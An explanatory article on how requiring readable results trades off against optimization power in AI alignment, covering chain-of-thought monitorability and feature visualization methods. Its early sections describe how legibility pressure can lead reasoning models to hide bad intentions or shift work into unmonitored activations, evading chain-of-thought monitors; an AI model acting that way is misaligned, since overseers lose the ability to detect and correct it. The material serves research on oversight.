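# The tradeoff between human legibility and optimization power in AI alignment techniques

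## What are legibility and optimization power, and why might they conflict?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. In many alignment techniques, a computer searches a vast number of possible images, texts or network settings for one that scores well on some measure. A person, or a weaker AI model standing in for a person, then reads the result to learn what the system is doing. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a text, image or argument. Optimization power is how far a search or training process pushes into rare, high-scoring outcomes. Both matter for pictures of what a network responds to, machine-written prompts, the reasoning that models write before they answer, answers written to be checked, and debates between models. They can conflict because the highest-scoring outcomes may not be ones that anyone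 can read.

This matters more the more overseers rely on reading, and at present they rely on it heavily. Companies deploy AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a common safeguard is a second model that reads what the agent writes and does. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this oversight possible for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

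### Networks, tokens and rewards

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The result for a particular input is called the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, often many billions of them, until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person reading them would learn almost nothing about how the network works.

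A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same probabilities yield a measure of how predictable the model finds an existing text of n tokens, its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

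Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after the ones before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If the four tokens of a phrase had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8. This is equivalent, on average, to a choice among 2.8 equally likely options at each step. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 give a perplexity of around 50,000 or more. Researchers often use low perplexity as a proxy for readability, meaning a measurable stand-in that a search optimizes instead. The proxy is rough, because text that repeats a single word or states a familiar falsehood in good grammar is also highly predictable.

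In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward may come from a program that tests whether code runs, from people's ratings, or from another network that predicts those ratings.

Reinforcement learning has produced models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the text also serves as working memory. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) builds on the argument that this text is a necessary part of the computation for hard enough tasks, while on easy tasks it may be a rationalization unconnected to how the model reached its answer. When a task requires written reasoning, an overseer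 can read part of the computation behind the answer.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

An explanation can be readable without being true, and neither property guarantees that it keeps us safe. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. One version of the system gives the reason in a sentence any customer can understand, but the sentence falsely says that the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. Another version produces a row of abbreviations and numbers that accurately means "postcode on list, reject", but customers can't read it without the key.

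Faithfulness is how well an account matches the computation that produced the behaviour. The sentence is legible but unfaithful, while the coded row is faithful but illegible to a customer. An auditor looking for discrimination by postcode is worse off with the sentence than with nothing, and can detect the discrimination from the coded row only with the key. The auditor cares about monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict or detect a given property of behaviour from the information available. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it broadly, counting a system's actions and other evidence along with its written output. Monitorability therefore depends on the system, the overseer and the question, so a text can be monitorable for one question and useless for another.

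Emmons and colleagues built this separation into their measurements. A language model grades each chain of thought for legibility from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), regardless of whether the reasoning is correct. A separate grade, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. A text in an unfamiliar language can score 0 on legibility and 4 on coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step. When the researchers deleted steps from good chains of thought, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed easy to read. They did not try to grade faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it.

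A text that misdescribes the model is different from one that misdescribes the world. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a real case of the second kind in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A model examined a piece of code and wrote that zero bytes hidden in the input would make the program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. The analysis was fluent but wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same zero byte. Two copies of a text of length n therefore need 2n + 1 bytes, which is exactly what the program reserves. A jury of three language models had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet it unanimously accepted the analysis, which human reviewers rejected. Across three models under test, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect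 analyses as incorrect. Such errors don't make the text unfaithful, since it may accurately record a computation that went wrong.

In the second case study, by contrast, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that cited an authority, but seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor worked on a small set of cases, and it remained unknown whether the written reasoning was faithful. Its success is weaker evidence for reading the reasoning than it appears, because a rule that used only the final answers did equally well.

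*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) arranges the properties that monitoring depends on as a chain. The reasoning text must exist, the model must need it, and people must be able to read it. The text must also reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and reading it must add something to watching actions alone. Legibility is one early link, and improving it does not by itself improve the later links. Monitoring can still be useful when the links are imperfect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will be missed.

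### Counting optimization in bits

The usual way to put a number on optimization power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best by the goal in question. Count those at least as good as the outcome the process reached, and divide by the total number. Then:

optimization power = −log₂( outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes )

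The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight possible outcomes. Achieving the second best means hitting a target of size 2/8, which counts as 2 bits of optimization. Each further bit halves the target, so an outcome that only one in a million candidates can match is worth 19.9 bits.

The measure has gaps, some of which Yudkowsky's readers pointed out at the time. It depends on which outcomes one counts as possible or, if they are not equally likely, on their probabilities without optimization. It uses only ranks, so it does not show whether the best outcome is slightly or enormously better than the second best. It also leaves out effort, so a search through a million candidates and a lucky guess get the same 19.9 bits if they reach the same outcome. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems, and offered it as a standard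 to reason with.

Counting outcomes is impractical for a trained model, so researchers often use KL divergence instead, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found clear trends with this measure within each training method. The paper warns against using it to compare methods, because a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour, and the score may not improve at all after a large untargeted one.

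### Why a constraint cannot raise the best score

Let X be the set of all candidates, L the readable ones among them, and f(x) the score of candidate x. Then

max f(x) over L ≤ max f(x) over X

because the best readable candidate is itself a member of X. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply this argument to machine-learned classifiers. They deliberately leave "interpretable" undefined, since the inequality holds whatever people decide to count as readable.

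In practice engineers often use a penalty instead of a hard boundary. The search maximizes

f(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures how unreadable the candidate is (the roughness of an image, say, or the perplexity of a prompt) and λ, a number of zero or more, sets how much that matters. A term like this is a regularizer, an addition that favours results with some wanted property. Raising λ can never raise the winner's score. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ and call their winners x₁ and x₂. Each winner does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

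f(x₁) − λ₁R(x₁) ≥ f(x₂) − λ₁R(x₂)

f(x₂) − λ₂R(x₂) ≥ f(x₁) − λ₂R(x₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives R(x₂) ≤ R(x₁), so the heavier penalty produces a result at least as readable by this measure. Substituting this into the first line gives f(x₂) ≤ f(x₁).

The inequality gives the direction of the effect but not its size. To estimate the size, suppose a search generates 1,000,000 candidates whose scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the best candidate scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to 19.9 bits of optimization power. Now suppose that only 1,000 candidates are readable and that readability is unrelated to score. The best readable candidate is the best of 1,000 random draws, which on average scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 10 bits. Requiring readability therefore lowers the best score by about 1.6 standard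 deviations and optimization power by about 10 bits.

Those 10 bits are log₂ of 1,000, the factor by which the readability requirement reduced the number of candidates. A larger search can recover the lost score. Among a billion candidates, a million would be readable, and the best of those would again score about 4.9, but the best candidate overall would score about 6.1.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that readability and score are unrelated. Suppose instead that the readable candidates average one standard deviation better than the rest, with the same spread. The best readable one then scores about 4.2, or 16 bits, which removes most of the loss. With an advantage of 1.6 standard deviations, the readable thousand contain the overall winner almost half the time. With a disadvantage of one standard deviation, the best readable candidate scores only about 2.2, or 6 bits. The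 loss for any technique therefore depends on whether the methods people can follow in that domain are also the ones that work. People can follow a method partly because it rests on real regularities, which is a reason to expect the two to overlap. But a strong Go program owes much of its strength to a network's evaluation of the board, which no short argument reproduces, and a version restricted to moves with a short written justification would presumably play worse.

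The score that a search maximizes may also differ from what people want. A classifier is scored on its accuracy on the training examples, but its users care about its accuracy on new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error on new cases into two parts. The first is the error of the best classifier in the permitted set, which a readability constraint can raise but never lower. The second comes from overfitting, where training picks a classifier that fits chance patterns in the sample, and a smaller set of options often reduces it. When data is scarce, this reduction can exceed any increase in the first part, making the readable classifier more accurate on new cases. There is little overfitting to reduce when data is plentiful, so any increase in the first part remains.

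Requiring a readable answer can also make a task infeasible without reducing accuracy. Suppose that a short logical formula, made of three lists of conditions joined by "or", fits some data perfectly. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can always find a formula of that form. An efficient algorithm does exist if the answer can be a much longer and less readable formula with the same truth table.

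### Three responses to legibility pressure

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect readability test. Real tests are proxies, and optimizing hard for a proxy tends to break its link to the thing it stands for (Goodhart's law). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an extreme form, overoptimization, in which further gains on the proxy reduce the true value. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that optimizing even a proxy that carries little information can improve on the status quo if the optimizer is weak enough.

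The damage depends heavily on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a simulation in which each candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and the search keeps the top scorer of up to 65,536 candidates, or 16 bits of selection. The winner's true value kept rising as the search grew when the errors were normally distributed. When the distribution occasionally produced gigantic errors, it never rose much above zero, because the search was selecting for the errors.

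Legibility pressure is any constraint, penalty, filter or reward that favours readable or acceptable-looking results. An optimizer under such pressure can respond in three ways. Any of these may produce the highest combined score, so none requires anything like an intention to deceive.

A developer can get a readable result by accepting a somewhat lower score, as in the example of the million candidates, or by using more computing time. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, reports that a developer can often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. This keeps capability the same and increases monitorability, but it takes more computation in total.

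Optimization can satisfy a proxy for legibility without producing anything readable or faithful. In the example of the million candidates, an automatic checker might pass all 1,000 readable ones but also, by mistake, 1% of the 999,000 others. The search would then choose from 1,000 readable candidates and 9,990 unreadable ones. The best of these scores about 3.9, well above the 3.2 from a filter that passes only readable candidates, but the chance that it is readable is only about 9%. To anyone who trusts the checker, legibility seems to require a smaller sacrifice in score than it does. The same thing can happen with faithfulness when explanations are rewarded for sounding right. The jury in the study by Li and colleagues let most of the wrong analyses through, which suggests that such a reward could leave a lot of room for unfaithful explanations. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing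 particular content in a chain of thought pushes models towards hiding bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers to prefer, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice".

Finally, the search can move the work to a part of the candidate that the penalty doesn't cover. If a candidate has two parts, u and v, and the penalty applies only to u, the search maximizes f(u, v) − λR(u). If v can do what u was doing, the search can make u simple and pleasant to read and leave the work to v without lowering f. In a reasoning model, u might be the written chain of thought and v the activations inside the network, which no reader sees. The extent of this shift depends on how much the model can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects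 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats that capacity as one of two warning signs and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up.

Work that has moved out of the readable text is hard to detect from readability scores and task performance, because both stay high, just as they would if legibility had not reduced optimization power. An overseer has to interfere with the text to tell the two cases apart. Davies and Bearman describe tests in which researchers alter or remove the written reasoning and check whether performance falls. If the model does just as well without that reasoning, it was doing the work elsewhere.

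## Why do pictures of what a neuron responds to need regularizers?

Researchers who study image-recognition networks encountered the conflict between score and readability early. A natural way to learn what a neuron in such a network does is to find the image that activates it most. Activation maximization builds that image from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the version that most later work starts from and used it to picture the units of GoogLeNet, an early network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

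### Climbing the gradient

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It begins with an image x₀ of random noise, runs the network on it and records the activation a(x₀) of the chosen unit. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Each pixel moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

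xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇ₓ a(xₜ)

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times (2,560 steps for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*). The target can be a single neuron, a channel (all the neurons that apply one filter at different positions in the image) or the output for a class such as "white shark". For classes, Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. A search on the probability can raise it by making the other classes less likely, without adding anything shark-like to the image.

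A simpler method is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate the neuron most, but those photographs also contain whatever usually appears alongside the feature it responds to. If a neuron responds to dogs' ears, its top photographs will show whole dogs, and probably lawns and owners too. An image generated from scratch can, in principle, show the ears alone.

### Why the unconstrained search finds noise

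Without regularizers, the procedure produces what Olah and colleagues describe as a kind of optical illusion for networks. The image is full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to the image, but a person learns almost nothing from it. Part of the cause is how these networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Some pixels feed into the result more often than their neighbours do, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and each optimization step adds a little of that pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues did not think this was the full explanation.

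A more general reason is that noise that produces the desired output is extremely common. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran the same kind of ascent from random noise many times, stopping each run once the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. An input image for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). The successful images varied in more than 130,000 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 20. Since every run started from noise, the search evidently could reach high confidence while the image was still noise. The result was similar for CLIP, which matches images to captions. Images optimized to match a nonsense string of letters varied in about as many directions as images optimized to match a real description.

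Readable images are therefore a tiny fraction of the high-scoring ones, and a search that ignores readability has almost no chance of producing one. A high activation doesn't mean the image is readable. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. They drove one channel to an activation of 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal operation. Even with several regularizers, the pictures for that channel were still noise that changed with the random seed at two of the three stages they examined.

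The same gradient produces adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. An adversarial search starts from a photograph and keeps the change small, while activation maximization starts from noise and lets the change grow. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses one procedure for both purposes on two kinds of image network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In both searches, many tiny pixel changes, each meaningless to a person, can add up to a large effect inside the network.

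### What a penalty adds to the picture

The obvious remedy is the penalized search described earlier, which maximizes a(x) − λR(x) for some measure R of how unnatural the image looks. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out what this amounts to. The image that wins the penalized search is also the most probable image under the distribution

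p(x) ∝ exp(−λR(x)) × exp(a(x))

The first factor is an assumption about what images look like, which does not involve the network. The finished picture mixes that assumption with whatever the unit responds to. Each family of regularizer makes a different assumption.

**Total variation and frequency penalties.** Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For an image of height H and width W,

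R(x) = (1/HW) × Σ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

In a 224 by 224 checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels, every neighbouring pair differs by 1, and the penalty is about 2. An image that is black on the left half and white on the right has only 224 such differences, and its penalty is 446 times smaller. The penalty keeps the search away from pixel-level noise, but it also discourages fur, feathers and sharp edges. The resulting smoothness may have nothing to do with the unit. *SALVE* (2025) still uses this penalty, together with one on large pixel values (λ times the sum of their squares).

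Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and blurring is equivalent to the penalty

R(x) = Σ c(k) |x̂(k)|²

where x̂(k) is the strength of wave k and the cost c(k) rises with its frequency. A bilateral filter, which blurs flat areas and leaves strong edges alone, loses somewhat less of the legitimate detail.

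**Random jitter and rotation.** Here the search maximizes the average activation over random changes τ to the image:

maximize E[ a(τ(x)) ]

Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A one-pixel shift turns a checkerboard into its negative but leaves an eye looking like an eye, so these changes rule out patterns that excite the unit only in exact alignment. They also build in the human expectation that an object stays the same when it moves a little, so a unit that really did depend on exact alignment would be hard to picture this way.

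**A decorrelated Fourier basis.** In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and the three colour channels rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues therefore ran the ascent on a set of wave strengths z instead of pixels:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and the fixed weights w make broad waves count for more, so a step of a given size changes coarse structure more than fine detail. A similar adjustment removes the correlation between colours. Every image remains reachable and the best image is the same, but the search takes a different route and ends at a different local peak. The authors could not tell whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regularizer. It did weaken fine patterns with every other regularizer switched off, which suggests that it does some of both. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and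 cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) still uses the technique, with weights that fall as a power of the frequency.

**Learned image generators.** A stronger option is to train a separate network G to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers z, and to search only over its inputs:

maximize a(G(z))

This rules out every image the generator cannot make, and the results look the most like photographs. But the generator also adds what it learned from its own training data. If it only produces ears attached to dogs, the picture for an ear-detecting unit will contain a dog, which brings back the problem with searching through photographs. Olah and colleagues warned that a strong generator makes it unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study. *DEXTER* (2025) applies this method with current tools, optimizing a text prompt so that an unmodified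 image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces pictures that activate the chosen neurons. Using a prompt adds another restriction. Zhou and colleagues prove that when no prompt can express what the unit responds to, such a search must stray further from natural images than necessary.

### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

The Fourier method worked on the networks of its time but failed on deeper ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, averaged the spectra of pictures the method had produced for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer. These pictures had a far larger share of their energy in fine detail than real photographs do. The researchers had not seen this with older networks. Adding more random transformations did not help.

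Their method, MACO, replaces the soft preference with a hard constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}), with r fixed at the average of |F(photograph)|

The reason is that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The constraint halves the number of quantities to optimize and removes the need to tune λ. At each step, MACO also crops the image at random and adds a little noise, whereas the older methods in the comparison used ten transformations. Its pictures always contain the same amount of fine detail as an average photograph. The method adds only a small assumption, a single average spectrum that contains no information about objects such as dogs or lawns. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that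 showing what a network responds to, including misleading cues, may sometimes require an image with a spectrum unlike a photograph's.

They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with plain pixel optimization, using 500 class pictures per network. The plausibility score measures how far each picture is from real photographs of its class in the network's internal representation. The FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, using another network's features. The transfer score is the mean accuracy of six other classifiers on the pictures.

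| Measure | Method | FlexiViT (transformer) | ViT (transformer) | ResNetV2 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transfer (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
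| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores best throughout, although its lead on FID is small for ResNetV2. Plausibility and FID scores both improve when pictures resemble photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance, so the transfer score is better evidence that the pictures contain something recognizable. In one study, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which copy would activate a unit more. MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct guess by 2.0 to 2.5 compared with no pictures. The Fourier pictures gave no significant benefit.

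The researchers also tested MACO without its aids to readability, which are random crops, added noise and a mask that fades out unimportant regions. On FlexiViT, removing them raised the logit from 5.12 to 11.7 but worsened FID from 211 to 325, so the aids had cut the logit by more than half. The Fourier method lost more activation and produced a worse FID. Its logit was 12.4 without the transformations and 3.22 with them, when its FID was 259. The amount of activation lost in making a picture readable therefore depends heavily on how well the regularizer separates noise from detail that people can use.

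### Methods since 2025

MACO is still used, for example to generate images in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), but newer methods produce much more recognizable images. Instead of maximizing the activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how strongly the network's channels respond to a set of reference photographs, which are either members of the class or the image patches that most activate the unit. It then searches for an image that produces the same distribution of responses. An image covered in repeated eyes matches poorly because it produces far more strong responses than any photograph does.

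CLIP correctly identified the class in 68% of the pictures VITAL made for the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, compared with 4% of MACO's and only 65% of real photographs. For ResNet-50, the figures were 67%, 13% and 69%. The 58 people in the accompanying study also found VITAL's pictures easier to identify. MACO did much worse here than in its own evaluation. Even ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of the MACO pictures made for it to the intended class. The two evaluations used different networks and image sizes, so MACO may be sensitive to its settings.

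Pictures that CLIP identifies as easily as photographs are clear partly because photographs guided them. VITAL's reference photographs show what tends to appear when a unit is active, including things that only accompany the cause, such as the grass around a bird when the unit responds to its beak. Görgün and colleagues try to remove these by weighting each response by its estimated contribution to the unit. The original reason for building images from noise was to separate what causes a unit's response from what only accompanies it, and how well VITAL does this depends on how good that estimate is.

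Zhou and colleagues keep the activation in the objective but use a diffusion model to represent natural images. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β a(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the unit pulls. They tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent image model, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's mixed activity into more specific features. They tuned each method to reach roughly the activation that the best photographs produce. Four people then rated the pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared meaning. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer, a method based on text prompts, 1.95. At this level of activation, then, a more readable picture need not activate the feature less. The comparison does not cover the higher activations that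 an unrestrained search can reach. The authors also warn that a model of natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski's diffusion-model study shows how much the pictures can depend on such imported material. They started each search from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the chosen feature turned up. Without that starting image, the search collapsed into noise for every feature and channel they tried during tuning. The sparse autoencoder's features often gave clear pictures, such as human figures, while single channels of the same layer mostly did not. The two kinds of unit also needed different regularizers. A total variation penalty and gradient smoothing helped the channels, but the features did better without either.

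A person's expectations about photographs are also a poor guide in some fields. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that simple activation maximization gave too little insight into networks trained on medical scans, and that accuracy could rise while the pictures became harder to interpret. Some researchers avoid synthetic images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the real image patches that most activate each feature. These patches are readable because they come from real images, but they can show only what the dataset contains.

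### Changing the network instead

All these methods leave the network alone and restrict the picture. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, did the reverse. Ordinary training minimizes the network's average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the error after the worst small change δ to each image:

minimize over weights θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

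Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. A network trained this way cannot let many tiny pixel changes add up to a large effect, so adding noise is mostly no longer an easy way to produce high activation. When the researchers ran gradient ascent on such a network without a regularizer, recognizable features appeared. Each unit produced the same concept whether the search began from noise or from an unrelated photograph, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

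Adversarial training contains a human assumption too, since the researchers choose changes that people would ignore. But the network now has that insensitivity itself, so a picture that reflects it is reporting a property of the network. A smoothness penalty offers no such assurance. (Whether pictures from any of these methods are accurate is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

Adversarial training makes the network less accurate on unaltered photographs. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 57.90%. On an easier version with nine broad classes, it fell from 98.01% to 92.39%, which almost quadruples the error rate. This loss affects everyone who uses the classifier, whereas a regularizer only lowers the activation in one picture. Users do also get resistance to attack. On the nine-class task, accuracy under attack rose from 4.74%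 to 81.91%.

Larger networks and better training have reduced the loss of accuracy without removing it. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust ImageNet models reach between 50% and 84% accuracy on unaltered images, against 93.58% for the non-robust reference. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust models were still substantially less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. Readable gradients can also expose private data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a recognition model. More robust models generally had gradients with more recognizable structure, and the gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

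The resulting network still classifies images very differently from people. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 networks and found that the more robust ones classified a narrower range of images with high confidence. Even the most robust accepted a vastly wider range than a person would, and only the few classes with the narrowest range yielded images that resembled their subject. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests that included robust convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training also produces a different set of weights, so a developer who deploys the more accurate ordinary network but inspects a robust copy gets clear pictures of a different network from the one in use.

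## Can a readable feature visualization be trusted?

A regularized visualization reflects both the network and the assumptions about images built into the regularizer. Engstrom and colleagues warned in 2019 that these two effects are hard to separate.

### Two explanations for one picture

The penalized search maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where a is the unit's activation and λR is the penalty. Let g(x) be any further preference among images. Adding it to both terms leaves the total unchanged:

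a(x) − λR(x) = [a(x) + g(x)] − [λR(x) + g(x)]

A unit with activation a, visualized with the penalty λR, therefore yields exactly the same image as a different unit with activation a + g, visualized with the penalty λR + g. Suppose g is larger for images of complete dogs. A picture of a dog could then come from a unit that responds only to ears and a regularizer that favours complete dogs, or from a unit that responds to complete dogs and a regularizer that doesn't favour them. Nobody can tell which from the picture alone, but someone with access to the network can find out by erasing everything except the ears and measuring the activation again.

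A viewer who knows that a penalty favours smooth images can discount the smoothness, but nobody can list the biases of a learned generator, because they are spread over many weights. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, asks whether the network under study ever learned the realistic overall structure in pictures made with a generator. Adding local detail is often enough to raise the activation, so the structure may come from the generator alone.

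People's preferences don't resolve the matter either, because they are evidence only of legibility. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports a study in which people compared images reconstructed from the activity in different layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and chose the more interpretable versions. They preferred at least a little regularization at every layer, and a lot of it for the deepest layers. To measure accuracy, researchers need a task in which people use the pictures to predict what the network does.

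### Synthetic pictures against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised such a task for channels inside GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or the photographs with the most extreme activations.

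In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. People without any reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew such networks well did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their clear pictures than on random ones.

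The synthetic images were informative, but less so than photographs found by a simple search through a collection. The test may have favoured photographs, because the two images participants chose between were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defended the design by saying that people mostly want to understand how networks process natural images. Still, a participant could choose correctly by matching grass with grass, without knowing that the channel responds to the bird standing on it. The task did not measure the supposed advantage of synthetic images, which is that they separate what a channel responds to from what usually appears with it.

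*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more. There were five groups of 50 participants, and each group saw a different kind of reference image.

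Participants who saw synthetic pictures were right about 67% of the time, and the groups with other references, including plain photographs, scored 66% or 67%. The group with no references scored 60%. Ignoring the unit and always picking the copy with the main object still visible would have scored 63%. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the other participants. Synthetic pictures did not show their supposed causal advantage, but photographs no longer had a lead either. These results concern one network and one visualization method. MACO's better results on the same kind of task suggest that the method was partly responsible for the weak performance.

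### Larger and newer networks

Bigger networks might be easier to read, since they have more units and could give each concept its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. Using the two-photograph task, they collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

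None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With photographs as references, people's scores were unrelated to the network's accuracy, and with synthetic pictures they seemed to fall as accuracy rose. Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures for every network. Synthetic pictures were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, which supports the case for changing the network instead of the picture, but photographs still helped far more.

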